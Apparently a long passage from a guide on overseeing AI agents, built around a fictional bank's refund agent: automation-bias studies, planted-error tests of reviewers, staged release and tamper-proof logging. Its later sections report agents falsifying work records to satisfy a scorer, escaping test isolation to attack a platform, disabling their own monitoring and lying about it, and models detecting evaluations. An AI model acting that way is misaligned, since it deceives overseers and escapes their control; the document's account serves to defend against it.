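In most experiments, the AI gives advice and a person makes the decision. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
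|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the cases with misleading suggestions. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so the figures measure how people respond to advice presented as coming from an AI, not how a real product performs.

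Reviewers trained to evaluate AI output critically can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group received unaltered recommendations and scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning. The other group received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases and scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, even though only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

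Evidence that appears to support a wrong answer can be especially persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought no source supported the AI, and in only 8 of 23 where they thought one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether the sources supported the AI. Still, a forged cancellation email could affect the bank's reviewers similarly, because it appears to support the refund.

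At Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, an AI tool checks clinicians' work by reading their notes during a visit and commenting on the diagnosis and treatment. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues), followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinicians. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, and the adjusted difference wasn't statistically significant. Clinicians with the tool kept better notes, however.

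Penda's clinicians also had to catch the tool's mistakes. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 records from 2024. The physicians found harmful recommendations from the tool in 115 records, and in 67 of these the harmful advice ended up in the final notes. The clinicians kept it out of only the other 48, or about 42%. The tool also helped clinicians remove the risk from their own first notes in 118 records.

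#### Lending, fraud and court cases

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether the AI was fair or discriminatory. A reviewer who sees one application at a time is unlikely to notice discrimination, because it usually shows only as a pattern across many applications. The lender also needs to compare outcomes between groups.

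Fraud review is closer to the dispute agent's task. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), professional fraud analysts reviewed card transactions that a model had scored as neither clearly safe nor clearly fraudulent. Explanations of the score brought no measurable improvement. The study tested whether explanations are useful, not how often analysts catch a model's mistakes.

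In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers caught most of an AI's mistakes when checking whether court cases against people who hadn't responded met a list of legal requirements. They also gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following its incorrect advice. Breaking the decision into separate requirements may have helped, because each one is easier to check than a general recommendation.

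### Experiments with agents that act

Reviewers must judge an agent's finished work or proposed step, often without having followed how the agent got there. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code was correct, in others a defect made a test fail visibly, and in others the defect was silent because the code passed the tests whose results participants could see. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling confident. Some ran only general checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

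*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of an agent that uses a computer. People missed small but important errors when they read the agent's record of its steps. A new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

In the largest test, run by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. They blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, which probably made them less careful.

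All three studies involved programming or general computer tasks, so a bank or hospital can't use them to determine what share of errors its own reviewers would catch. But an incorrect refund that passes every rule in the gateway is much like code with a silent defect, and nothing else will alert reviewers to the error.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers also need the skill to recognise a mistake, and they may lose it if an agent does the work for them. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the colon that can become cancerous. The study, reviewed by Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, compared 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before and 22.4% in the three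 months after.

The drop may have other causes. The two groups of patients differed, and the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed 4,712 patients at one centre and found no such drop in examinations done without AI. The Polish researchers describe their work as a source of hypotheses in a reply published with van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

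Van de Sande and colleagues distinguish automation bias, a failure of judgement in a single case, from the gradual shift as people practise a task less and turn their attention to other tasks. They recommend having people regularly work with the AI switched off, and measuring performance separately with and without it. The bank could have each reviewer settle a few disputes a day from the evidence alone. This would also better prepare reviewers to take over if staff had to suspend the agent.

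### Does required oversight make bad systems acceptable?

Ben Green, a technology policy scholar at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that oversight rules can do harm. Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight they require. The policies therefore give a false sense of security and make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty systems. When a system does harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the person assigned to oversee it. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it, produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both to public review.

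In a 2019 study described in *Man and machine* (2026), Green and Yiling Chen asked people to predict outcomes for criminal defendants. Those who saw an algorithm's recommendation were more accurate than those who didn't, but less accurate than the algorithm alone.

Some writers see these failures as a reason to design oversight better. The legal scholar Johann Laux accepts that overseers are unreliable and argues for building that distrust into institutions, for example through limited terms and decisions by more than one person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second. It sets out two conditions for human control: the system has to respond to people's reasons, and its behaviour has to be traceable to someone who understood it and could influence it. HIIG, a German research institute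 that studied credit decisions, defends human judgement more directly and considers people indispensable in ambiguous cases.

Green's evidence is strongest against rules that merely require a person to be present and, as the court study suggests, weaker against oversight that an organisation has tested. Green wrote about governments, but the demand for evidence applies just as well to a bank that tells its examiners that a person approves every large refund.

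### The dispute among supervisors and firms

Banks and insurers raised similar doubts at three roundtables the Bank of England held in late 2025. According to the Bank's summary (Bank of England, 2026), agents "challenged" the concept of a human in the loop, and several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems can do.

In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) of a 9 February meeting, members noted that keeping a human in the loop "may become increasingly strained" as firms adopt agents and use them in markets as well as the back office. One member suggested that errors may become hard to detect unless firms monitor the parts of a system in real time. The members come mostly from financial and technology firms, and their opinions are not the Bank's policy. In June, one of the consortium's working groups still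 listed a human in the loop among the features that can make AI explainable and transparent, according to the Bank's minutes.

By May, officials of the Bank and the Financial Stability Board were putting overall accountability ahead of human approval, but the board's final text in October asked for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses. These positions are compatible because oversight includes setting an agent's limits and monitoring its results, as well as approving its actions. The Asian Banker reported that the board's draft favoured higher-level oversight of agents, through limits and monitoring, because reviewing every decision doesn't scale.

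They lead to different priorities, though. Making the head of card disputes accountable gives that person a reason to fund better controls, but it won't stop a wrong refund at 14:20. Requiring approval might, if the reviewer is likely enough to notice the error. How much a bank should rely on approvals therefore depends on how often its reviewers catch errors, which it can measure.

### Measuring reviewers before launch

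The bank can plant known errors among sound cases and count how many its reviewers catch:

1. Staff choose 1,000 past refunds above $200 for which they have established the right outcome.
2. They alter 50 so that approval would be wrong, using only errors that the gateway would let through.
3. Reviewers work through all 1,000 in random order on a copy of the real screen, at the normal pace of 200 a day. They know that the bank is testing the process, but not which cases it has altered.
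4. The bank counts the planted errors they catch and the sound refunds they refuse.

The last count is necessary because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every error. The test takes about 100 hours of reviewers' time. It will probably overstate how well they catch errors in normal work, because 5% of the test cases are wrong and people look harder when errors are common. To include 50 errors at the expected rate of 2%, the bank would need 2,500 cases and 250 hours.

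Suppose the reviewers catch 35 of the 50, or 70%. With so few errors, the true rate could be quite different. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the plausible range:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is 0.70, *n* is 50 and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, so the range is about 56% to 81%. If 2% of the 200 daily refunds are wrong, reviewers miss

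200 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.70) = 1.2 a day,

or between about 0.8 and 1.8 across the interval. These refunds average $610, so the bank would approve roughly $730 of wrong refunds a day, or $267,000 a year.

The overall rate also depends on which errors the bank plants:

| Planted error | Planted | Caught | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund is larger than the evidence supports | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| The merchant's terms rule out a refund | 15 | 11 | 73% |
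| The customer's email is a forgery | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| All | 50 | 35 | 70% |

If all the real errors involved forged emails, reviewers would miss about 2.4 a day. The bank would do better to verify those emails with merchants than to ask reviewers to pay closer attention.

Fifty errors are too few to judge individual reviewers. Each of the five would see about ten, and if one caught seven, the 95% confidence interval for that reviewer's catch rate would be about 40% to 89%.

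Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose making such tests standard practice so that an organisation notices when its staff come to trust AI too much. After launch, the bank could plant one error a day and have a new set of 50 in under two months. Software outside the agent has to mark each planted case so that no money moves if a reviewer approves it.

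#### Signs of rubber-stamping

A high approval rate is weak evidence of rubber-stamping. If 2% of refunds are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of them. At 40 refunds a day, that reviewer would refuse less than one a day on average, so it would be hard to distinguish them from someone who approves everything. The difference is easier to see over 20 working days, when the perfect reviewer would refuse about 16 of 800 refunds and the person who approves everything would refuse none.

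The bank can also record how long each case takes and whether the reviewer opened the evidence. A reviewer who averages 40 seconds on cases that need six minutes is almost certainly not reading them. But Dissanayake and colleagues warn that activity on a screen doesn't prove someone is evaluating the work. A reviewer who knows about the measurement can open every attachment and wait. It is harder to catch planted errors that way, so the bank should use time and activity records mainly to decide where to look.

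### Which remedies work

A forgery that fools one reviewer will often fool another, so adding a second reviewer catches fewer errors than it would if the two made mistakes independently. If two reviewers each caught 70% of errors independently, both would miss 9%, and about 0.36 wrong refunds a day would get through instead of 1.2. If the second caught only 40% of what the first had missed, 0.72 a day would get through, and the second review would add 20 hours of work a day. The second reviewer shouldn't see the first one's decision, and has to check approvals as well as refusals. In Utah's trial of prescription renewals, second doctors looked only at the renewals that the first had questioned.

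The evidence for rotating reviewers to other work is only indirect. Reviewers in Anthropic's test did worse over long sessions, which suggests that breaks might help, but the test didn't compare people who rotated with people who didn't. The permission requests in the test also took seconds to review, while the bank's refunds take six minutes, so the bank can't assume that its reviewers will tire at the same point.

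Reviewers who must give a written reason may just write "evidence checked" 200 times a day. There is better evidence for having people decide before they see the AI's answer, which reduces over-reliance according to *Trusting the Tool*. For the 20 largest refunds, the bank could hide the agent's proposal until the reviewer has entered the cancellation date and the amount due. This wouldn't eliminate over-reliance. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, all the physicians recorded their own answers first, but many still abandoned correct ones when a source seemed to support the AI.

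A randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, supports warning reviewers about doubtful cases. In it, 72 physicians with AI training reviewed six cases, three of which came with deliberately wrong ChatGPT recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show how much the traffic light contributed.

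People can also ignore good warnings. In the Penda trial, experts rated the advice in 92% of 1,000 serious alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and not at all in 23.2%. False alarms often lead people to stop using an aid, so before adding a warning to the screen, the bank should test how many valid refunds it would flag.

In Anthropic's test of its own product, an AI that checks another AI's commands blocked 89% of the dangerous ones, while people blocked 13.6%. People caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed, so the two together would have blocked 89.6%.

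The Asian Banker reports that some members of the International Organization of Securities Commissions are also experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems. A dangerous command is often recognisable from its text, but a refund based on a forged email may look entirely normal to both a model and a person. The bank should therefore test any AI checker on the same 50 planted errors to see whether it catches the nine forgeries that the human reviewers missed.

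## Testing an agent and releasing it in stages

The 50 planted errors measure how well the bank's reviewers catch mistakes, not how often the agent proposes a wrong refund. The 2% rate used so far is only an assumption, so the bank also needs to test the agent before it pays anyone.

Testing should cover the agent as a complete system, with its instructions, tools, permissions and gateway in place. Suppose a European merchant's email confirms a cancellation on 04/05, meaning 4 May, and the sub-agent that reads attachments enters 5 April on the form. The main agent then refunds a charge from 20 April, which the customer owed, because the form shows that the cancellation came first. A test of the main agent alone would miss the fault, since that agent applied the rule correctly to the form it received. The test permissions should also match the live ones, or the agent may pass by using access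 it won't have after release.

A bank should decide what counts as a pass before it sees the results. The Financial Stability Board prefers thresholds set in advance, and notes that testing an agent involves judging its actions as well as whether it reached its goal. In one of the board's case studies, a large bank postponed a machine-learning model for its trading business because the model didn't consistently outperform the simpler one already in use. The fictional bank sets these thresholds:

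| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal | Result that permits the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Wrong decisions on known disputes | What happens when the agent acts | At least as accurate as clerks on 1,000 settled disputes |
| Simulation with fake accounts | Wrong, repeated or unfinished actions | How real customers behave | Correct records and only permitted steps in five runs of every case |
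| Adversarial testing | Weaknesses that testers look for | Attacks nobody has thought of | No attack gets past a fixed limit, and honest claims still succeed |
| Shadow running | Errors on the live mix of cases | The effects of the agent's actions | No serious error in 30,000 cases |
| Limited pilot | How customers and fraudsters respond | Very rare errors | No more complaints or reopened cases than clerks have |
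| Wider release | Problems of volume and season | How a later version will behave | A month without a serious error before each increase |

### Past cases and fake accounts

The bank can test the agent on past cases at little expense and establish the right outcome for each. It should deliberately add rare types of cases, because 1,000 disputes picked at random may not include one involving a bankrupt airline. It also has to check the old decisions, or the agent will be marked wrong for disagreeing with a clerk who made a mistake. But past cases can't show how a customer would respond to the agent, so if it asks a question that no clerk asked, the file won't contain the answer.

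In a simulation, the agent works with invented customers and copies of the bank's systems. Testers can make the copied ledger record a refund without confirming it, to see whether the agent tries to pay twice. They can also look for the failures that *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) associates with customer service, such as giving incorrect information or misunderstanding what the customer wants.

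A simulation can accept actions that a real system would reject. MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work in patients' records, checks that an agent's order is in a readable format and returns a success message without carrying out the order. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues found in *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) that agents sent some orders to an address that the record server would have rejected. A hospital that relied on the benchmark's success messages could launch an agent whose orders never arrive. *PhysicianBench* (2026) comes closer to a working hospital by giving each task its own isolated record server and returning the order that the agent created.

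### Why one success is weak evidence

An agent that succeeds only 5% of the time still has a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding on its first attempt, so one good demonstration does little to rule out a low success rate.

Even a high success rate falls quickly over a series of attempts. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that it completes eight in a row is

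0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66, or 66%.

Repeating the same task also shows whether an agent fails at random or always on the same tasks. Two agents could both average 95% and fail differently. If one fails at random on any task, it gets a given task right eight times in a row only 66% of the time. The other might fail every time on the same 5% of tasks. The bank could send that 5% to clerks, but it has no such remedy for random failures. Researchers measure consistency with a score called pass^k, which counts a task only if the agent completes it in all *k* attempts.

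Even pass^k can miss differences in what an agent does. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 50 MedAgentBench tasks five times each with identical inputs. When the agent used one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, set to vary its wording, it placed orders in 43 of the tasks, and the orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 tasks it placed an order on some runs but not others, and in 28 it recorded a different code, value or dose. Yet the benchmark failed every run in 22 of the 43 tasks, so the scores for those tasks did not reflect the variation.

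Even with the model's randomness turned nearly off, orders differed in 11 of 21 tasks, although their clinical content didn't. The researchers used small models that a hospital could run on its own computers, and they don't claim that the rates apply to other models. The bank can easily copy their method by running each simulated dispute five times and comparing the refunds, notes and messages as well as the marks.

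### What benchmark scores say about finance and health care

A supplier may offer a published score as evidence that its agent is ready. In finance, one of the hardest tests is τ-Banking, in which an agent must find the bank's rules among roughly 700 documents while serving a simulated customer. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) reported in March that even leading models completed only about 25.5% of tasks on a single attempt, and that reliability fell sharply over repeated attempts. In July, *Learning on the Job* (2026) still put the published results at around 25%. The best models reached only about 40% when researchers put the necessary documents directly in the models' instructions, so searching explains only part of the difficulty.

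Those scores come from models of early 2026, and stronger ones have come out since. They also don't predict well how the dispute agent will perform, since it has six tools and one kind of task. The benchmark grades a task by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one, so an agent could pass even if it viewed a neighbour's account along the way.

In health records work, Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a success rate of 91% on MedAgentBench for an agent using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The agent's developers had given it new instructions, worked examples, a memory and simpler tools. When Bellibatlu and colleagues tested small models with the original set-up, the models passed between 18% and 31% of runs, on tasks that can involve changing a record. The models, software and selection of tasks all differed, so we can't tell from the gap which mattered most. But a hospital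 that changes the model or the tools can't assume the 91% still applies, because a score describes only the agent that was tested.

Newer health benchmarks test more of the job. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), an agent interacts with a doctor, a patient and the patient's records using 18 tools, three of which simulate changes to the records. No public benchmark contains a hospital's own forms, permissions and routines, so a good score is a reason to begin testing an agent but can't replace any of the stages.

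### Adversarial testing

Customers in most benchmarks are honest, but *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) had a simulated caller try to defraud four banking agents in 107 scenarios. The agents each handled between 49% and 65% of the scenarios safely. These August results are preliminary, and each agent attempted each scenario only once, so chance alone could move a score by about nine percentage points either way.

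First-party fraud, in which customers make false claims about their own accounts, was among the agents' most common weaknesses. It includes disputes that the account's history contradicts, which are the main way to cheat the dispute agent. Other scenarios depend on what happened earlier in the conversation. For example, a transfer between a customer's own accounts is normally fine, but not after the caller has admitted the money belongs to someone else.

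The marking is strict enough that an agent can stop a fraudster and still fail because it gave staff the wrong reason for referring the case to them. The tests also measure the agent's judgement, and a gateway would stop some of the attacks whatever the agent decided. For example, one scenario involves a cash withdrawal limit $10 above the maximum, which a fixed rule can catch every time.

Testers should try to fool the dispute agent with hidden instructions, forged emails, purchases split into small charges and claims that contradict earlier ones. They should mix in honest claims and change their approach after each failure. If the agent approves a $150 refund because of a forged email, no fixed limit has failed, but the bank can use the example in the later stages.

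### Shadow running and rare errors

In shadow running, the agent works on live cases, but software records its actions without carrying them out. Clerks settle the disputes as before. The agent now handles messages from the real mix of customers, including those who write in capitals or attach a photograph of a screen.

The bank sets a stricter standard here for serious errors, such as refunding a charge that its own records show to be valid or promising a customer money it doesn't owe. Suppose the agent handles 300 cases without one. If its true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

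(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If an agent makes no serious errors in a set of test cases, the 95% upper bound on its serious error rate is about 3 divided by the number of cases. This is called the rule of three, and the 1.2% limit for the first 250 patients in Utah's prescription trial comes from it. For 300 cases without a serious error, the bound is 1%, so an agent handling 1,800 small refunds a day could still make up to 18 serious errors a day.

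| Clean cases | Upper bound on the error rate | Serious errors it allows among 1,800 refunds a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 18 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.8 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 0.18, or about one every six days |

At 2,000 disputes a day, 30,000 cases take 15 days. If the agent makes one serious error in that time, the upper bound on its serious error rate rises to about 1 in 6,300. If engineers then change the agent to fix the fault, the count starts again, because the earlier cases tested a different version.

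Nobody can read 30,000 cases closely in 15 days. Software can compare each of the agent's proposals with what the clerk did and send only the disagreements to reviewers. If the agent and the clerk disagree in 3% of cases, reviewers will have 900 cases to read, which takes 90 hours at six minutes each. This method misses any error that the agent and the clerk both make, so reviewers should also check a random sample of the cases where they agree.

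#### When cases aren't independent

The rule of three assumes that cases are independent, but disputes come in groups. If 20 customers complain about the same gym, an agent will probably get all 20 cases right or all 20 wrong, depending on whether it reads the gym's terms correctly. The bank therefore learns little more from the 20 cases than it would from one.

A common approximation for the number of independent cases that a sample is worth is

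*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*),

where *m* is the size of each group and *r* measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for independent cases to 1 for identical ones. If the 30,000 disputes come in groups of 20 and *r* is 0.1, they are worth about 10,300 independent cases, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 3,400. If *r* is 1, they are worth only 1,500, and the bound is 1 in 500. A test without errors can't reveal *r*, so the bank has to estimate it from mistakes in earlier stages.

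A test run at only one time of year can also miss some kinds of cases. A 15-day run in March would include no Christmas returns and perhaps no bankruptcies. Another 15 days in March would add cases but little variety, so the bank may learn more from a second, shorter run in December.

Shadow running also can't show what the agent's actions would have caused. The customer never receives the agent's message, so she can't reply to it. When the agent requests a refund, the software has to make up the ledger's response, and everything the agent does afterwards depends on that response.

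### The pilot and wider release

In the pilot, the agent settles real disputes. The bank gives it 5% of refunds of up to $200, or 90 a day. For the first two weeks, people approve all 90 before payment. This takes nine hours a day, which is the time the review plan sets aside for samples. After that, the bank pays the refunds before reviewers check them the next day.

Software should assign the disputes at random. If managers choose simple ones for the agent, it will look better than the clerks whether or not it is. The pilot should also last long enough for problems to appear, since a merchant may take weeks to object to a refund. Over 60 days, the agent would settle 5,400 disputes. Even if it made no serious errors in that time, the rule of three implies that its true rate could still be as high as about one a day at full volume, so the pilot can't replace the 30,000 shadow cases.

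The gateway's limits have to match the pilot's smaller scale. When the agent handles 5% of small refunds, it normally pays out about $225 an hour. Under the full limit of $10,000, a faulty agent could pay out more than 40 times that amount before anything stopped it. The bank therefore sets the pilot's limit at $500 and raises it as the agent takes on more work.

It then doubles the agent's share each month. The agent takes on refunds above $200 later, and these still need approval. Some problems appear only when the agent handles many cases. For example, fraudsters may start studying the agent only once it settles every dispute, rather than one in 20. The clerks should therefore keep settling some cases, as a comparison and so that they can take the work back.

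### Do agents behave the same way outside tests?

Respondents to a UK consultation on live testing warned that a model can behave very differently in use than it did in earlier validation tests, according to the FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025). This can happen because the cases it handles differ from those in the tests, or because it recognises when it is being tested.

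*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested how well models could distinguish test material from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. Models and people both found tests easier to spot when the transcript showed an agent at work.

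Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that awareness of being tested made models less likely to act covertly. If the dispute agent behaves the same way, a clean result in a simulation may be partly due to the agent recognising that it is being tested.

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, describes agents that reasoned at length about how the test would be scored. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read the records of their work, and looked for ways to falsify them. METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it assessed. The incident shows how far agents may go to satisfy a scorer, but not whether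 these agents would have recognised a disguised test, because their task had an obvious goal.

A bank can make its tests harder to recognise. Pai and Xian removed account names such as "acct_victim" and "acct_mule" from their scenarios because the names gave away the answer. The bank should likewise avoid obviously artificial data, such as a customer called Test User 7 whose transactions are all for $100. Shadow running also helps because it uses real cases. If the agent breaks a rule more often in shadow running than in the simulation, the bank should rely on the shadow result and find out what differed between the two.

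### Containing the test environment

The Hugging Face incident is also a warning about where to run tests. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared service for installing software. About 700 of them later joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive was to learn how the scorer worked. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had received tasks that were accidentally impossible.

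The test involved tens of thousands of agents working on hacking tasks, so it provides little evidence about how likely a refund agent is to attack anyone. But the same weakness in isolation can occur in other tests, because two test systems that share a software store, a mail server or a log are connected, even if the design shows them as separate.

The fictional bank should therefore give its simulation no network route to the real ledger and use credentials that don't work there. It should keep the test records where the agent can't change them, and check that every task has a permitted solution. If engineers fill the simulation with a copy of live data, the agent may accidentally email thousands of real customers about refunds that don't exist. The bank can prevent this by using invented addresses and blocking the mail server.

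### Testing with a supervisor's help

Some supervisors help firms through the later stages. In April 2025, the FCA (2025) proposed AI Live Testing, in which firms would try out AI in live use with regulatory support. It resembles the MHRA's AI Airlock for medical products.

The FCA received 67 responses, 15 of them from firms it regulates. Respondents said deciding when a model is ready can be subjective. They asked whether 90% accuracy is enough or 95% is needed, and whether AI should match people or clearly outperform them. A few pointed out that firms often evaluate models individually but then link them in agents, so they also need to test how the models interact. These are the respondents' views, not FCA policy.

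The first group of firms, which included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, was due to start in October 2025. In April, the FCA (2026) announced a second group of eight, including Barclays, UBS and Experian. This group's projects include agentic payments, which are the most similar to the dispute agent. Advai, a company that tests AI systems, is the FCA's technical partner.

The scheme has so far produced more guidance than evidence. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice that draw partly on the scheme. Its three main subjects are the treatment of customers, governance and operational resilience, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The second group finishes testing at the end of 2026, and the FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, outsiders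 can't judge whether supervised testing finds faults that a firm's own tests would miss.

### Which changes require new tests

The Financial Stability Board advises firms to take account of recent changes to a model, its data or conditions in the real world when they decide how much to test. For the dispute agent, the bank might use these rules:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | Every stage before the pilot |
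| Instructions that alter what the agent decides | Past cases, simulation, attacks and a short shadow run |
| New tool or wider permission | Risk classification, then simulation, attacks and shadow running |
| New format or behaviour in a connected system | Simulation |
| New gateway limit | Tests of the gateway, and a count of past refunds it would have held |
| New kind of dispute | Past cases of that kind, then shadow running |
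| Spelling correction in a fixed message | None beyond reading the message |

If the supplier released a new model every month, 15 days of shadow running would take up half of each month. The bank can save time by replaying the 30,000 recorded cases with the new version and comparing its actions with the old version's. If they differ in 2% of cases, reviewers have 600 cases to examine, which takes 60 hours. A replay fails when the new version requests data that the old one never read, so the bank has to run those cases in the simulation. The bank also needs some new live cases, because engineers may have adjusted the agent to suit the recorded ones.

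A supplier may also change a model without telling anyone, as respondents to the FCA complained. The bank should ask for a fixed version and run the same 200 test disputes every night. If the agent normally gets four wrong and one night gets 20 wrong, something has changed. A rise from four to six could easily be chance, so this check detects only large changes.

Under the bank's review plan, people also approve the first 100 refunds after a model change. This should expose an obvious fault, but 100 refunds without an error rule out only error rates above about 3%.

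## Recording, stopping and recovering from an agent's actions

If the bank's nightly check shows 20 errors instead of four, staff have to stop the agent, find the refunds that the changed model has already paid and correct the wrong ones. The gateway limits the damage in the meantime, but the bank can trace that damage only if it recorded each action properly when it happened.

### The record of one action

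At 14:20, the gateway held a $150 refund because it would have pushed the hourly total over the cap. An investigator should be able to reconstruct that refund from its record:

| Part of the record | Entry for the $150 refund |
|---|---|
| Who delegated the task | The customer, who filed the dispute in the bank's app at 14:12 |
| Agent and model | The dispute agent's own identity, its instructions (version 31) and the supplier's model version |
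| Inputs | The complaint, the attachment, the sub-agent's form and the card transaction |
| Tool call | Add a refund of $150 to the ledger for this case |
| Rule applied | Hourly cap, version 4: $9,900 + $150 is over $10,000, so hold |
| Approver | A named reviewer, who approved the refund at 14:41 |
| Result | The ledger accepted the entry, and the payment system confirmed the payment |

The bank needs the model version to tell whether a run of bad refunds began with the supplier's update, and the rule's version to tell whether the gateway failed or somebody had raised the cap that morning. Every entry should also carry the case number, so that staff can match the gateway's records with those of the ledger and the card system.

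### Keeping records out of the agent's reach

In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring during routine programming work. Both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One then falsely told its user that it had not removed the monitor. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation yet.

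The dispute agent has no permission to change its logs. However, the bank's engineers may use a programming agent to maintain the software that writes them, and that agent could delete the logging code while cleaning up the software. A person should therefore approve every change to logging. The records should go to a separate store that allows new entries but no changes to existing ones, and someone who doesn't run the agent should run the store.

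The bank can test whether its records are complete by comparing the refunds the gateway allowed each day with the payments that went out. A payment without a gateway record means some route bypasses the gateway. The bank also needs an alarm that goes off when records stop arriving, because monitoring that somebody has switched off raises no alerts. The agent makes a call about every seven seconds on average, so ten minutes without a record on a busy afternoon needs an explanation.

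#### The privacy cost

Thorough records hold a lot of private information. A disputed pharmacy charge can reveal an illness, and a log that copies every email gives a thief a second place to find the same information. Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC's framework lists logs among the new data that a bank may have to govern, and mentions retention, deletion and data minimisation as privacy considerations.

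The bank can store each email once, in the case file. The log then holds only the email's location and a short code computed from the file, which would change if anyone altered the file. The bank has to keep the case file as long as it keeps the log. Regulation Z, which implements the Fair Credit Billing Act, requires card issuers to keep evidence of compliance for two years, so two years is a sensible minimum for both.

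Keeping less data makes investigations harder. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, describes alerts that customers receive when an agent may have misread its instructions. If a customer has chosen not to let OpenAI retain any of its data, the alert may not include a reason.

### What a model's written reasoning is worth

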